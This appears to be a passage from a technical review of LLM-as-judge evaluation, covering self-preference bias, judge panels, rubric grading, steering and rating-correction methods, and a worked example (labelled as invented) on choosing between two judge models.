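Combining judges works better when each assesses something different. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges that each scored one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. A small network trained to combine their scores explained 57.8% of the variation in the target ratings, compared with 49.8% for a plain average and 35.3% for the best single judge. But the target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a student and a professor, so it is unclear whether the network would also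 match people's ratings better.

A five-judge panel needs five times as many calls as a single judge. The panel has failed if it does worse than its best member on a labelled sample.

### Grading against a checklist

Replacing an overall verdict with a list of yes-or-no criteria leaves the judge less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether this removes self-preference. Twelve models from five families answered the same tasks and graded one another, and themselves. Two of the benchmarks had criteria that a program could check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench supplied 5,685 tests for 177 problems. The measure is a ratio:

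ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, the value for no self-preference, but only two were significantly above it. The bias was much larger on code. The table shows the largest judge from each family, alone and as part of a five-member panel that decided by majority. The last column gives the same ratio for the panel's verdicts on that model's programs.

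| Judge | Accuracy alone | Ratio alone | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.83 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 was both the most accurate of the twelve judges on code and the most biased. This is possible because bias here is the ratio of two error rates, which can be large even when a judge makes few mistakes. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failed tests and 0.5% of other models' has a ratio of 20. GPT-5's ratio could be high because faults in its programs are harder to spot, so the researchers sorted the programs into four groups by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and was zero in the easiest.

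The panel reduced the ratio for four of its five members on code, while on IFEval the reductions were too small to be sure of. GPT-5's own vote can't alone explain its remaining ratio of 4.18. A majority of five needs at least two other judges to pass the same faulty program, so judges from other model families probably miss GPT-5's mistakes too.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a panel benefits more from accurate judges than from judges of different model families. They base this on a regression covering 2,497 possible panels, but it predicts the average bias of the members when they judge alone, so it provides little evidence about what makes a panel fairer. Its coefficient for accuracy is positive, meaning the more accurate judges were more biased.

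On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with nearly 49,000 criteria, the reference was the majority verdict of five models. After adjusting for each judge's usual strictness, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. Criteria that describe a fault were more prone to bias than those that describe a merit. A checklist also takes more work and computation, since someone has to write the criteria and the judge may need a separate call for each. On IFEval, dropping the criteria with the most disagreement between judges reduced the bias, so disagreement is a useful warning sign.

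*Judging the Judges* showed five judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings and lists. Four of them preferred markdown, by margins of 40 to 76 percentage points, while two people who read 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. This preference would favor a judge's own answers if they were full of headings, so giving all answers the same layout is an easy precaution in any judging format.

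A better prompt can also save money. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people in 71.0% of comparisons when it used scoring criteria, reasoned first and saw the answers in both orders, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at about $0.015, roughly fifteen times the price. The difference in agreement is within the margin of error of about 5 points.

### Steering the judge

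A tester can also try to correct the judge itself. Mahbub and Feng replaced words in each judge's own answers with synonyms, which made some judges more accurate overall and others less accurate. A more drastic method, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it judges.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors to Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity as it compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers calculated one kind of vector as the average difference in activity between unbiased and biased verdicts, and trained the other kind directly to make the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary in biased cases. They also retrained the judge on the reference verdicts. The table shows how many of the original votes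 each method reversed.

| Method | Biased votes for itself | Correct votes for the competitor | Correct votes for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Trained vector, authors hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Trained vector, authors shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| Retraining | 49% | 8% | 11% |

Accounts of this experiment differ because they draw on different rows of the original table. Mahbub and Feng's statement that steering reversed about half of the judge's correct votes for itself fits only the trained vector with authors hidden. The table also has a row for a prompt that warned the judge about the bias, which lists 0%, 88% and 100%. If all three were reversal rates, the warning would have reversed every correct vote for itself and none of the biased ones. The last two figures are more likely the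 shares of votes that the judge kept.

The averaged vector biased the judge against its own summaries, whether or not they were better. Suppose 100 verdicts include 20 biased votes, 40 correct votes for the competitor and 40 correct votes for the judge's own answer. With authors hidden, this vector would correct about 19 of the biased votes but make 44 of the correct ones wrong. The trained vector would correct 19 and make about 39 wrong. Retraining would correct about 10 and make 8 wrong. However, retraining used all the available examples of each kind, so its result may not carry over to new ones.

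The reference verdicts are also a problem. People who checked 283 of them agreed with 90.5% in the cases where the judge had correctly chosen the competitor, but with only 43.8% in the supposedly biased cases. More than half of the "biased" votes may therefore have been right by human standards, in which case reversing 97% of them would make the judge worse.

### Pulling ratings toward a consensus

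Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, leave the judge alone and adjust the ratings calculated from its verdicts. Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after every comparison:

change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

With the usual K of 32, a model that had a 60% chance of winning gains 32 × (1 − 0.6) = 12.8 points for a win. UDA trains a small network to choose K and soften the result for each comparison. The network compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can discount a win for an answer that resembles the judge's. If it set K to 10 and lowered the result from 1 to 0.8, the same win would add only 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2 points.

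The training uses no human labels and pulls every judge's ratings toward the average of all ten judges. On 100 new prompts, the spread between judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Before the adjustment, judges rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Afterwards, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher.

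But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings already correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, so a tester who has verdicts from all ten should average them. UDA is more useful to someone who can train it once on many judges and then has to rely on a single one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may over-correct good judges and reinforce a bias that most judges share. When they removed the features based on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

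### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt. The judge picks the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer picked on most of them wins. The judge still compares each pair in both orders. The idea is that a familiar style has less influence when the judge compares answers on a single criterion, such as accuracy, than when it gives an overall impression.

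Across four judges that favoured themselves, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of this, with a drop of 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three judges' bias fell by about 19% on average if 31.5% is the mean of the four percentage drops, but by only about 10% if it is the drop in the four judges' average bias. Asking the judge to reason first sometimes increased the bias slightly. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before.

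Part of the improvement could come from less consistent verdicts, because the measure counts only answers that win in both orders. Suppose the new prompt turned 30% of LongCat's stable verdicts into reversals and changed nothing else. LongCat's rate of picking its own answer would fall from 0.741 to 0.519 and its baseline from 0.434 to 0.304. Its measured self-preference would fall by 30% without any change in which answers it favours.

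| Correction | What it needs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | A neutral editing model and one extra call per answer | The judge loses more correct votes for itself than it gains elsewhere |
| Steering | Access to the model's internals and labelled examples | The judge also abandons its correct votes |
| UDA | Verdicts from many judges (450,000 in the study) and about eight hours of training on one graphics card | Judges agree more with one another but less with people |
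| Five separate choices | Longer replies | More reversals, or lower accuracy on clear-cut pairs |

### What to report

Readers can judge an evaluation for themselves if it reports:

- the verdicts in both orders, with the reversal rate and any ties listed separately
- how often the judge voted for its own answer when that answer was right and when it was wrong, with the number of pairs in each group
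- how often it voted for outcome-matched wrong answers, the control introduced by Roytburg and colleagues
- how far its support shifted after the same kind of edit to its own answers and to other models' answers
- how the result changes when each judge leaves the panel.

*Who Judges Matters* also recommends recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer. If the judge assigns much higher probabilities to answers from its own model family, familiarity may be affecting its verdicts.

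### From raw verdicts to a decision

In this invented evaluation, a company can use its own model, A, or an outside judge, B. Both compare A's answers with a competitor's on 1,000 questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. A's answer is right on 600 of them. Both judges see every pair in both orders.

| Judge and type of pair | A's answer wins both times | Competitor's answer wins both times | Reversal |
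|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, own answer right (600) | 540 | 24 | 36 |
| Judge A, own answer wrong (400) | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| Judge B, A's answer right (600) | 408 | 108 | 84 |
| Judge B, A's answer wrong (400) | 96 | 232 | 72 |

Counting each reversal as half a vote for either answer gives:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 7.6% | 15.6% |
| Votes for A's answer when it is right | 93% | 75% |
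| Votes for A's answer when it is wrong | 45% | 33% |
| Win rate for A's answers (they deserve 60%) | 73.8% | 58.2% |
| Net bias toward A's answers | +13.8 points | −1.8 points |
| Correct verdicts | 77.8% | 71.8% |

Judge B wrongly gives A's answers 132 wins and fails to give them 150 wins they deserved. It looks far less biased only because these two kinds of error nearly cancel.

The company then shows Judge A other models' wrong answers to the 400 questions that A failed. Judge A votes for these 37% of the time, so its surplus is 8 points, or 32 of its 180 harmful votes. It would probably have made the other 148 mistakes whoever wrote the answer. Removing the surplus would therefore raise its overall accuracy by at most 3.2 points, whereas switching to Judge B would lower accuracy by 6 points.

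Next, the company swaps two synonyms in each of A's answers. Judge A's support for its own wrong answers falls by 5 points, compared with 1 point when the same edit is made to other models' wrong answers. That suggests some of its favouritism depends on wording. But its support for its own right answers also falls, by 3 points. The edit corrects 20 verdicts and makes 18 others wrong, a net gain too small to justify an extra call for every answer.

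If the company wants to show users the better of two answers, it should keep Judge A without the edit. Judge A is biased, but it picks the right answer 60 more times per 1,000 questions than Judge B.

Judge B is the better choice for catching A's mistakes before they cause harm. It rejects 268 of A's 400 wrong answers, compared with 220 for Judge A. But it also raises 150 false alarms, compared with Judge A's 42, so the company needs people or another system to review them.

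For a ranking, the company could use Judge B or correct Judge A's win rate. Since that rate mixes the votes for right and wrong answers, the deserved share is

deserved share = (win rate − harmful rate) / (legitimate rate − harmful rate)

For Judge A this gives (0.738 − 0.45) / (0.93 − 0.45) = 0.60, as it should. Suppose that on a new set of questions without an answer key, Judge A gives its own answers a 69% win rate. The corrected figure is (0.69 − 0.45) / 0.48 = 0.50, so the apparent lead is a tie. The correction works only if both rates stay the same on the new questions, and an error of 3 points in the harmful rate would move the result by about 3 points. Both rates can change with the competitor, so the company should label a new sample of pairs whenever a new model enters the ranking.
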